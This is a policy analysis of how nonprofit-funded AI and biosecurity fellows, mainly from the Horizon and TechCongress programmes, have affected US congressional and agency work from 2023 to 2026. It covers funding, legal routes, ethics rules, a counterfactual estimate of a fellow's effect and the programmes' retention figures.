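# What philanthropically funded fellows and staff changed in US AI legislation and agency work, 2023–2026

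## Who the fellows are, who pays them and what they do

Since 2022, American nonprofits have paid for specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity, known as fellows, to work for limited terms in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. The office that takes in a fellow and directs the work is called the host office. Much of the money comes from donors who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, chiefly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Nobody has directly measured what these fellows, many of whom became permanent staff, have changed in American bills, letters and agency decisions. The donors' outlook has also become a political target. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and many of its adherents fear that advanced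 AI could destroy humanity. Trump administration officials spent September 2026 attacking the movement by name, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

Host offices are interested in fellows because they are short of people who understand the technology. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974, until House Speaker Newt Gingrich shut it in 1995. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it, and notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found in October 2026 that apparently there was still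 no aide on any House member's personal staff who worked on AI alone. Most technical knowledge sits with committee staff, whose briefings personal aides adapt to their own member's priorities. For a personal office, a fellow whose salary comes from outside is expert help at almost no cost.

### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the Horizon Fellowship, the programme at the centre of the dispute. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had earlier helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that technical people with no policy experience were risky hires for the think tank and that few programmes existed to train them. He had no legal entity of his own, so Open Philanthropy, which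 was also the think tank's main funder, housed the project and provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows.

That first class had 15 members. Open Philanthropy listed ten placements in think tanks, three in federal agencies and two in the Senate. Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. The agency hosts were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the policy office of the Department of Defense and a pandemic-response unit of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Senate hosts were Martin Heinrich's office and a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee.

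Accounts differ on how far the funder shaped the selection of fellows. Zwetsloot has said that he ran the project independently from the start. An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico, for its October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy valued "ideological diversity" and did not ask for a particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship does not include that wording.

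Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022 and has since widened its list of donors, though by how much is hard to establish. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that it received about $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Of that, $11.8 million came in a single 2023 grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders. Nearly 60 per cent of the total came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The account holder recommends the grants, but the filings name only the charity. Safety-aligned funders, meaning donors who aim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, therefore supplied at least two-fifths of the money, and possibly a good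 deal more.

Other named donors are small by comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentioned the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and the latter gave $25,000 over two years. Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), and its fundraising policy rules out donors who want to buy particular policy outcomes. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists spending of $4.2 million in 2023 and 11 employees.

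A candidate passes through four stages. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a reprint of Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, sets them out:

1. Selection, by written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applicants need knowledge of their technology but no policy experience.
2. Training, from January to March, part-time and remote. It covers the workings of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis, and closes with a weekend in Washington.
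3. Matching, in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, and the offices decide whom to take.
4. Placement, usually from the summer. Horizon pays the salary and the host organisation directs the work.

Applicants choose a track for Congress, the executive branch or think tanks, but junior fellows may go only to think tanks. Horizon chooses the pool from which offices pick but does not assign anyone to an office, and this matters for any claim about influence.

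The base salary for most fellows rose from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for 2027, and for junior fellows from $70,000 to $78,000. A new grade of senior fellow, who will lead workstreams and advise senior officials, will earn $190,000 or more. Fellows also receive a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the aim was to pay enough that nobody would refuse because of money, but not so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Terms last six months for junior fellows and twelve for the rest, and may be renewed.

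Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and its 2026 cohort of 35 was its largest so far, according to its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In July 2026 Horizon added a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which according to Opportunity Desk sends experienced specialists to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as a place can be found.

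### TechCongress, AAAS and programmes that place nobody

Horizon followed two older fellowship programmes. TechCongress, which places fellows only in Congress, has sent technologists there since 2015. Khan counts nearly 140 of them in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, including 15 who started in January 2026. TechCongress has broadened its definition of a technologist to include journalists, geneticists and economists, and it now recruits for climate, government services and science funding as well as computing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed fellows in Congress since 1973, and it also places them in federal agencies. One of Horizon's first 15 fellows had already held an AAAS fellowship at the National Science Foundation. When reporters questioned the Horizon model, Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman both cited these two programmes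 as precedents. The comparison holds for the mechanism, in which a nonprofit pays a salary while an office directs the work. It is weaker on funding, because Horizon's largest known donor has a strong and specific view about AI, the subject on which most of Horizon's fellows work. Horizon has also made fellowship grants to TechCongress, according to Cause IQ.

Some programmes called fellowships do not place anyone in government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs a summer fellowship in Washington. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes participants who spent June to August on supervised research projects. The "Congressional Fellowship" in the Alliance for Health Policy's *2025 In Review* (2025) is a course for early-career aides who already work for Congress. Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, which has offered mentoring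 and career grants of up to $100,000 to more than 60 people but does not place them in government. Counting participants in these programmes as placed fellows would overstate the number of outside-funded people working in government.

### Legal routes and supervision

Politico wrote that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows outside nonprofits such as Horizon to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the claim in late 2025. The law's text supports the claim about agencies but gives little support to the claim about Congress.

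The Act permits temporary postings, known as IPA assignments, between federal agencies and outside employers. These employers include state and local governments, universities and, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §3371*, nonprofits that advise or train governments or universities. An organisation like Horizon plausibly fits. The government host must be a "Federal agency", which the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, defines as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a handful of legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. The list omits members' offices and congressional committees. It does cover "similar agencies" of the legislative branch that the Office of Personnel Management deems appropriate, but the legislative bodies listed are support institutions,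 a senator's office is not much like them, and neither source cites a decision that would include one.

Fellows in Congress come under the chambers' own rules. Rule 41 of the Senate, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, forbids an office or committee to use anyone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a year unless that person is a Senate or government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as an employee would. Working slightly shorter hours does not exempt a fellow, because the Senate Ethics Committee attaches to its agreement form a passage from the 1977 debate on the rule that treats someone working 95 per cent of a normal week as full-time. The supervising senator or officer must also file the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), giving the fellow's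 weekly hours, outside pay and the name of whoever provides it. A standing order, the U.S. Senate's *Persons Not Full-Time Employees of Senate*, also requires committees to report such people every month. For a Horizon fellow, these papers would list Horizon as the sponsor but would not list Horizon's donors.

The House administration and ethics committees have separate guidance, which treats a fellowship as an educational programme whose sponsor keeps paying the participant. TechCongress and Horizon both describe their fellowships as educational. Khan calls the TechCongress year "essentially, a master's in Congress", and Horizon refers in its tax filing to an educational experience for experts.

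The Senate's conduct code covers matters such as gifts, outside income and conflicts of interest. Within those rules, the office decides which subjects a fellow handles, and the fellow may do nearly anything a salaried legislative aide does, including drafting. Some ethics specialists think this arrangement should change when a sponsor's donors have a stake in the subject. The host controls the fellow's day-to-day work. Horizon's terms give the host full direction of the work, and Senator Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the Horizon fellow in his office always worked under senior aides and legislative staff.

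### An ordinary week

A congressional fellow's week follows the member's calendar. Before a hearing on AI, the fellow reads the witnesses' written testimony, writes a short memo on the issues and drafts questions for the member to ask aloud or send to the witnesses afterwards. Fellows also draft letters to agencies and companies, which the legislative director and the member approve before other offices are asked to sign. For a bill, the office describes what it wants in ordinary language to the Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who write the statutory text. The fellow checks whether the draft does what the member intended (for instance, whether a definition covers the right AI models) and sends back corrections. Meetings with companies, advocates, academics and other offices' aides fill much of the remaining time. Because the work goes out under the member's name, a fellow's contribution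 is hard to see from outside.

This roughly matches an Open Philanthropy web page that promised fellows work on "drafting legislation" and on educating members and colleagues about technology. Photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum that senators held in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows. Many fellows have less glamorous duties. The 2026 list in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* names AI among the duties of nine of the 15 fellows. One House member's fellow covers space, cybersecurity, energy, environment, financial services, trade and education, and the fellow at the House Appropriations Committee is improving how the committee tracks its proceedings.

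Fellows in agencies work less on bill text and more on administration. They write briefing papers for officials, comment on other offices' drafts and run programmes. One of Horizon's first fellows helped run the free COVID test and mask programme at the Department of Health and Human Services, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to fill the post. Think-tank fellows write research and reports on topics including Russian biotechnology and auditing AI tools for equity.

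### Placements by party and branch

Horizon's split by party and branch is public only in pieces, from different dates.

| Group | Think tanks | Agencies | Congress | Party of congressional hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's first class, 2022 (Open Philanthropy) | 10 | 3 | 2 | One Democratic senator, one Senate subcommittee |
| Horizon, total to late 2025 (Washington Examiner) | No count | No count | 15 | 9 Republican, 6 Democratic |
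| TechCongress, January 2026 (TechCongress) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 8 Democratic, 6 Republican, 1 committee with no side given |

The Washington Examiner's figure refers to "congressional offices" and may leave out some committee placements. If it is complete, fewer than one in five of the 80-odd fellows whom Horizon had placed by January 2026 went to Congress. More of them went to Republicans than to Democrats, which is consistent with Republican control of both chambers in that period because, as Irwin points out, the party in power hires most committee experts. The personal offices that Politico identified in October 2023, when Democrats held the Senate, belonged to two Democrats (Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal) and two Republicans (Mike Rounds and Todd Young). On these numbers the programme does not look partisan, but the numbers don't show whether it pushes a particular view of AI in both parties,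 as its critics allege.

Those critics see a steering effect, a shift of policy towards the funder's priorities. Lazzaro (2023) made the charge most bluntly in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Horizon and supporters such as the donor advisers at Founders Pledge, in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, see only a capacity effect, in which better-informed offices do well what they had already decided to do. On the third view, fellows change little, because members set the direction and another aide would have done much of the same work.

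## What would have happened without the fellow

Supporters, critics and sceptics of these fellowships disagree about the counterfactual, which is what the same office would have done in the same year without a fellow. Nobody can observe this. An office without a fellow still has to deal with AI, because its member sits on a committee that holds hearings, companies ask for meetings, and somebody has to write the memos. A fellow's effect is therefore smaller than the fellow's output, and how much smaller depends on who would have done the work instead.

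The office has four main alternatives. It can hire a specialist with its own money, take a fellow from another programme, or hand the subject to a generalist, meaning a legislative aide who already covers several other subjects. It can also rely on the research and draft text that lobbyists and think tanks offer for nothing. The fellow's effect is the worth of the fellow's work minus the average worth of these alternatives, weighted by how likely each one was:

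effect = c − (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …)

Here c is the value of the fellow's contribution, each a is the value of what one alternative would have contributed, and each p is the chance that the office would have turned to that alternative. The chances add up to 1. The sum in brackets is displacement, the part of the work that someone else would have done anyway.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. The fellow's work is worth 1. Without the fellow, the office would have had a 0.2 chance of hiring its own specialist, whose work would have been worth 0.8; a 0.4 chance of finding a fellow from another programme, whose work would have been worth 0.9; and a 0.4 chance of giving the subject to a generalist, whose work would have been worth 0.3. Lobbyists and think tanks are not counted separately, because someone in the office has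 to read what they send, and the generalist's 0.3 already includes their help.

displacement = (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.64

effect on the office = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

A donor also has to subtract the value of what the fellow would otherwise have done that year. If there was a 0.5 chance that the fellow would have done useful work on the same problems elsewhere, worth 0.3, the expected loss is 0.15. This leaves 0.21, about a fifth of what an observer in the office would have credited to the fellow.

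The table below shows how the result changes when each input is lowered or raised by 0.2 and the others stay fixed. The exception is the generalist's chance, which falls or rises to offset any change in the chance of a hire or of another fellow.

| Input (starting value) | Final effect if 0.2 lower | Final effect if 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the fellow's work (1) | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Chance of another programme's fellow (0.4) | 0.33 | 0.09 |
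| Chance of an own hire (0.2) | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Worth of the fellow's work elsewhere (0.3) | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Worth of another programme's fellow (0.9) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Worth of the generalist's work (0.3) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Chance of useful work elsewhere (0.5) | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Worth of an own hire's work (0.8) | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The quality of the fellow matters most. A fellow only a fifth less useful than the one in the example has almost no effect, because decent substitutes were available. Fellows may well fall that far short early in a placement. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr 2018), an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned, draws on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. One fellow admitted that at first he had probably made more work for his colleagues, who had to fix what he did. Most fellows could carry serious responsibility within two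 months, so the slow start takes up a modest part of a year-long placement but a large part of a summer one.

The next step is to estimate the chance of finding another fellow, and then the chance that the office would have paid for a specialist itself. Public records are most useful for judging the office's own hiring.

### What an office could have paid for

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, a limit unchanged since 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025). The member may also employ four more people who are part-time, temporary, shared with another office, on unpaid leave or paid interns. Fellows do not count towards the limit under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026). The *Handbook* also bars members' personal offices from hiring consultants or borrowing staff from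 federal agencies. A member who wants an expert for a year without using a staff position therefore has few options besides a fellowship.

House members' office budgets are also tight. The allowance that pays for a member's staff, travel and district offices averaged $1,928,107 in 2025 and had not risen since 2023. The House Appropriations Committee's 2026 bill kept funding for member offices at existing levels. The allowance formula includes $1,434,751 for staff, or about $79,700 for each of the 18 permanent posts, although members may move money between purposes.

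That sum covers an ordinary legislative assistant, whose median pay was $80,110 in 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). It does not cover a Horizon fellow's salary, which was $113,000 for the 2026 class according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. An office that matched the $130,000 Horizon offers for 2027 would pay its AI specialist more than the median pay of a legislative director ($122,657), who usually supervises the policy staff.

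Committees have more room to hire. The Speaker sets each House committee's staff ceiling, and fellows don't count toward it either. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026), a committee can also hire consultants for up to a year, with approval, and borrow agency experts numbering up to a tenth of its ceiling. Its pay is closer to what a specialist might accept. The median professional staff member earned $120,873 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). Senators have a budget but no limit on staff numbers. Their office accounts averaged about $4.6 million in fiscal 2025, including $665,700 for legislative assistance.

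The chance that an office would have hired someone itself therefore varies too widely for a single figure of 0.2. That figure is probably too high for a House member's personal office, since Irwin found that apparently no such office had hired an aide for AI alone after three years of AI in the news. It may be too low for a Senate committee with jurisdiction over technology.

Agencies have larger budgets but hire slowly. In its case for donating to Horizon, Founders Pledge describes government hiring as slow and hard to navigate, and says government pays scientists and technologists much less than private employers do. The Office of Personnel Management has for years put the average time to fill a federal job at about 100 days, and a freeze stopped most civilian hiring for much of 2025. A fellowship is quicker for the agency, which joins the process only at the matching stage, but not for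 the applicant, who waits about a year to start work. If the agency would otherwise have filled the same post a few months later, the fellow's effect was to start the work those few months earlier.

### Whether free labour can displace a hire

One could argue that a fellow cannot displace anyone, because a fellow costs the host no salary and fills none of its posts. If the office was going to hire an AI specialist, it still has the money and the vacancy to do so. On this reasoning, the office's own hire is no longer subtracted, and the effect on the office in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.52.

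A fellow can lead an office to put off creating its own AI post, because an office needs a reason to hire as well as a budget. Once a capable fellow covers AI, the office has less reason to use a scarce post on the same subject and may hire a press aide instead. The delay doesn't reduce the office's headcount. TechCongress brings a new class every January and Horizon brings one most summers, so an office that keeps getting fellows could put off creating the AI post for years.

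The nearest evidence concerns interns. In 2019 Congress began to fund paid interns for members' offices separately from the main allowance, and in the House those interns do not count towards the staff limit. For an office manager they are much like fellows, extra help at no cost to the office's budget. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, a 2026 analysis of House payroll records, Awan found that core entry-level posts (staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides) fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, or 16 per cent. More than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025, and offices now advertise for specific jobs such as a spring legal intern. Awan calls this a substitution of interns for entry-level staff.

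Interns may well have displaced some entry-level staff, but Awan also points out that budgets have lagged behind inflation, which would have squeezed entry-level posts with or without interns. Interns also answer letters and telephones, work that every office already paid someone to do, whereas hardly any House member had an AI post for a fellow to displace. The payroll figures make it plausible that some offices with fellows put off hiring their own AI staff, but they don't show how common this is.

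On paper, the ethics rules should prevent displacement of paid staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* says interns do not replace the duties of regular employees, which fits poorly with Awan's figures. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says volunteers' help must not "supplant the normal and regular duties of paid employees". For fellows, the committee requires only that the programme mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars the use of fellowships to perform the core functions of Senate employees.

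Yet TechCongress (2026) advertises a job in which fellows "perform duties similar to other Congressional staff". If offices followed the rules strictly, fellows would cause little displacement but would also bring offices little benefit, and both sides of the argument assume that offices do benefit.

According to Shorr, TechCongress hopes for the reverse of displacement, in which a good fellow convinces an office to create a permanent technology post. Its founder, Travis Moore, told a House committee in 2021 that Congress was hiring technical staff, including former fellows (TechCongress, *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, 2021). When a fellowship leads to a post that would not otherwise exist, the fellow's effect outlasts the placement and the formula understates it. Displacement can happen in Congress too. In one of Shorr's cases, an aide left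 and the office had the fellow do the aide's job until it hired a replacement, which may have let the office take longer to hire.

Someone could settle the matter by comparing the payrolls of host offices with those of similar offices that never had a fellow, to see who created technology posts and when. The House publishes its payroll every quarter, but matching it to fellows is harder. In its *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026), the American Governance Institute, which campaigns for a stronger Congress, proposes a study of how the House could track its fellows better. Senate supervisors have to file reports on their fellows, but when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, examined 2,014 of these reports going back to 1988, it found many forms missing or inaccurate (*Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*).

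### Other fellows, generalists and lobbyists

An office that doesn't get a Horizon fellow can seek one from another program. TechCongress now runs an AI Security Fellowship alongside its general one. The Department of Defense and Congress share a Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen modeled on TechCongress and wrote into the 2020 defence bill. Stanford University sends students to Washington for ten weeks each summer.

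Each of these programmes has a limited number of fellows. TechCongress aimed to recruit 20 for 2026, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, and placed 15. If the number of other fellows is fixed, an office that takes one leaves a second office without one. The second office then has to hire someone or fall back on a generalist, so the loss moves to that office. If the second office in the example chooses between hiring and a generalist in the same proportions as before, displacement across Congress falls from 0.64 to 0.47, and the effect of the Horizon placement rises from 0.36 to 0.53. The 0.36 figure is right only if other programmes would have found the money and people to fill the gap.

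If a fellow had dropped out, the programme could probably have found a replacement. TechCongress typically received 200 to 300 applications per cycle, Moore said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. For a class of 15, that would mean 13 to 20 applicants for each place, so the runner-up may be nearly as good as the chosen fellow. If the runner-up would have achieved 90% as much, the chosen fellow's own effect on the office is only the remaining 10%. If the whole programme disappears, so do the money, training and introductions, and the runner-up doesn't go to Congress either. An applicant deciding whether to take a place should therefore expect to make a much smaller difference than a donor deciding whether to fund the programme.

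How well a generalist would have managed depends on the task. Moore had been a House aide for six years and found himself "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up", he told Roll Call for *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and experts were hard to find. Shorr's interviewees valued fellows most in meetings with companies and advocates, where a technologist could tell whether a claim was nonsense, which a generalist can't easily do. But one of the more experienced fellows attributed his success to being "an activist more than a technologist", which suggests that an able aide with no technical training could have done a good part of the job. The generalist's 0.3 might be 0.6 for a letter to an agency and close to zero for judging a company's safety tests.

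Outside groups fill some of that gap. The Senate Ethics Committee advises that Senate offices may accept research and legislative language from them, as long as the office does not direct the group to do Senate work. Draft text is therefore nearly always available, whoever is on the staff, but the groups that write it usually have a stake in the result. A generalist who copies a flawed definition from a lobbyist's draft may produce a worse result, by the member's own standards, than doing nothing. In that case, the fellow's effect is larger than the example implies, because the work done without the fellow would have had negative value.

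Little is known about what the fellows would have done elsewhere. All the current and former fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. If so, the chance that they would have done similar policy work anyway may be below 0.5. But the programme had paid these fellows, and they were speaking to an organisation deciding whether to recommend it. If a fellow would otherwise have done safety research at an AI company, that work might have been worth far more than 0.3 to a donor who cares about catastrophic risk.

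So far "worth" has meant a capacity effect. If it means a steering effect instead, the same formula gives a different result, because another programme's fellow is no longer a near-perfect substitute. A TechCongress fellow might analyse a bill almost as well as a Horizon fellow, but neither a TechCongress fellow nor a generalist has a special reason to favour Open Philanthropy's concerns. If a Horizon fellow did push an office towards those concerns, hardly any of that push would have happened anyway. The defence that someone else would have done the work therefore addresses a claim about capacity but not the charge of steering, which depends on whether the fellow's advice differed from what the office would otherwise have heard.

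### Offices that ask for a fellow

Comparing offices that had AI fellows with offices that did not would almost certainly overestimate the fellows' effect. In seven of the ten hosting decisions in Shorr's sample, the member's committee assignments were the deciding factor. Offices took a technologist because they were already handling technology bills and hearings. Horizon's matching also favors offices active on AI, because an AI specialist will naturally approach members who work on it. House rules also allow members to select or approve the fellows who work for them.

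Senator Martin Heinrich hosted one of Horizon's first fellows, but he had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon placed anyone. If his office produced more on AI than the average senator's, crediting the fellow with the whole difference would ignore Heinrich's existing interest in AI.

This selection also changes the inputs to the formula. Without one, an office keen enough to want an AI fellow would be more likely than most to hire a specialist or give the subject to its best generalist, which raises displacement. But a keen office also uses a fellow well, putting the fellow's drafts in front of the member and getting them into hearings, while an indifferent office might leave an equally good fellow sorting constituents' letters. Selection therefore raises both the fellow's contribution and the value of the alternatives, and nobody can tell from the outcome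 alone which rose more.

Offices that asked for a fellow and narrowly failed to get one would make a fairer control group than offices that never asked. TechCongress and Horizon could make this comparison themselves, since they must know which offices they talked to and which of those did not get a fellow. Comparing the same office before and after it had a fellow would also be fairer, provided its member had not just joined a new committee.

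### From a letter to a law

The effect also depends on what one counts. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

- office output, such as memos, letters and hearing questions
- bill text
- enacted law
- agency practice, meaning what officials actually do

Fellows most often influence what their office produces. Seven of Shorr's ten fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings in the office, but only two on bills. A letter needs little more than the member's approval to go out, but its value depends on the reply. One fellow thought letters shamed their recipients into acting. Another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

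Work on bill text is rarer, and more people share the credit. In the summer of 2024 Allison Jia, a Stanford student, worked for the Senate's homeland security committee on a bill about how federal agencies buy and use AI. Jia was on a team that consulted more than 100 companies, advocates and agencies, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024). Jia presented evidence against some of the bill's definitions, and the staff changed them. This contribution is documented, but with so many outsiders reading the draft, somebody else might have raised the same objections.

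The bill did not become law before that Congress ended. In recent Congresses, only 1 or 2 per cent of bills have become law under their own number. If the fellow in the earlier example has an effect of 0.36 on a bill's text, and the bill has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the expected effect on the law is 0.36 × 0.02, or about 0.007. If officials then carry out the provision as written 70 per cent of the time, the expected effect on agency practice is about 0.005.

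A fellow can have a larger expected effect in two ways. The first is to get the same text into a bill that is likely to pass. If a provision in the annual defence bill has, say, a 30 per cent chance of surviving to the end, the expected effect on the law is 0.108, fifteen times as large. One of Shorr's fellows worked on amendments to bills already in progress for this reason. The second is to make the bill itself more likely to pass, by finding a co-sponsor or removing an objection. Raising the chance from 2 to 3 per cent gives (0.03 × 1) − (0.02 × 0.64), about 0.017, more than double the effect of better drafting alone. These two changes affect the estimate more than anything in the table above, and both depend on understanding how Congress works, which is not what makes an AI specialist attractive.

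Agency guidance does not need a vote in Congress and can take effect within months, so when fellows help write it, their work is much more likely to change practice than work on a bill. The change may be short-lived, because the next administration can withdraw the guidance without congressional approval.

Some of the work produces no legislation to count. One of Shorr's fellows called other congressional offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided and tried to talk them out of it. Sometimes this worked, and the office did not introduce the bill.

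## What the programmes' own records and evaluations show

Horizon and TechCongress know where their fellows went, but they cannot know what the host offices would have done without a fellow. Both publish figures on fellows' destinations, mostly in recruitment calls and job advertisements. The figures are hard to use because the programmes seldom say how many people a percentage is based on or what they counted as success.

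### Placement and retention figures

Horizon repeated its figure of a 100 per cent placement rate in its January 2026 job advertisement. Fellows have to persuade a host to take them, so the figure does show that hosts want what Horizon offers. But Horizon counts think tanks as hosts, and ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, so five of that class went into government. In the same advertisement, Horizon reported more than 80 full-time fellowship placements since 2022 and more than 100 experts in policy roles. The larger total probably includes the 35 people who were still in training that month. TechCongress (2026) brought 16 fellows to Washington in January 2026, and its list of placements, published in the spring, has 15 names.

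Retention, the share of fellows who stay in government or policy work after the placement ends, is harder to establish. The table lists the claims, including the count in TechCongress' December 2025 post *From Fellows to Staffers*.

| Who gave the figure, and when | Share who stayed | Out of how many | What counted as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, undated, when Horizon had placed 50-odd fellows | 100% | Fellows who had finished, number not given | Policy and public service roles |
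| Horizon, mid-2025 | More than 90% | "Dozens" of alumni | Full-time roles in policy and government |
| Horizon, January 2026 | "A large majority" | Alumni, number not given | Policy and public service careers |
| TechCongress, undated | More than two-thirds | Number not given | Staying in the public sector |
| TechCongress, undated but earlier than the next row | 24% (30 people) | 123 placed | Full-time congressional staff |
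| TechCongress, December 2025 | 27% (35 people) | 130 placed | Full-time congressional staff |

Claims about Horizon have softened as the number of alumni has grown, from all alumni to more than nine in ten, and then to a large majority. This may only mean that different people wrote the text, but it may also reflect the 2025 hiring freeze.

Horizon's figures depend heavily on what counts as policy. In its 2025 call, Horizon listed two think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, among the places where fellows had worked. A think-tank job therefore almost certainly counts as a policy role, so a fellow who spent the year at a think tank and then took a permanent job there would count as retained without ever having worked in government. The 2025 wording requires a full-time role, which ought to exclude graduate school, but the looser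 wording of the other two claims might not exclude a fellow who left to take a policy degree.

TechCongress applies a stricter test in its staff counts, including only fellows who became full-time congressional aides. Its totals are still inconsistent, since Khan's later total of nearly 140 fellows included 15 new ones, which implies fewer than 125 before them and not 130. That difference changes the rate by less than two points. A bigger problem is that TechCongress describes 35 alumni as "serving as staffers" when the 35 appear to be everyone who ever became an aide, so the number still working in Congress is lower if any have left. If the two-thirds claim also holds, roughly 40 per cent of fellows went to public jobs outside Congress.

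Any such count also misses people who can't be found. FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes an attempt to follow former fellows of federal technology programmes through LinkedIn and public CVs, since the government does not track them. A "surprising number" had left no public trace within a year. People with a job title to advertise are easier to find, so a retention rate based on public profiles is probably too high. The report also suggested that one reason fellows leave is that they start looking for government jobs too late. The search needs to begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends, which is halfway through a one-year term or earlier.

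### Whether staying creates a technology post

In its 2023 case study of TechCongress, the Siegel Family Endowment found fellowships effective for introducing expertise but "challenging and inefficient" to sustain. The foundation preferred pathways into permanent staff jobs.

The five fellows who converted to staff jobs in 2025 give mixed evidence that placements lead to new technology posts, as TechCongress hopes. Three took what look like technology posts. One became a technical policy adviser to the Senate homeland security committee, covering AI and quantum computing. Another advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres, and the third joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on technology exports. The other two became legislative assistants to House members and may have filled ordinary vacancies. One covers labour, trade, manufacturing and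 consumer protection as well as technology, and the other covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade. A member who hires a computer scientist as a legislative assistant probably gets better technology advice than before, but has not set aside a permanent post for it, so the next legislative assistant may be a generalist again.

### The 2018 evaluation of TechCongress

David Shorr's evaluation of TechCongress gives more detail about work inside congressional offices than any of these counts. Travis Moore, TechCongress' founder, wanted to know how a newcomer on a one-year term becomes useful, and what technologists and congressional aides learn from each other. Shorr also asked how fellows get members to examine technology more closely, which issues attract the most interest on Capitol Hill, and how TechCongress should train people.

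The ten fellows he interviewed were both members of the 2016 class, three from 2017 and five who were then serving. He waited until the serving fellows' third month to interview them, so that they had something to report. He nearly always spoke to the supervisor after the fellow, so he could ask the supervisor about the fellow's account. Four of the seven supervisors worked for Democrats and three for Republicans.

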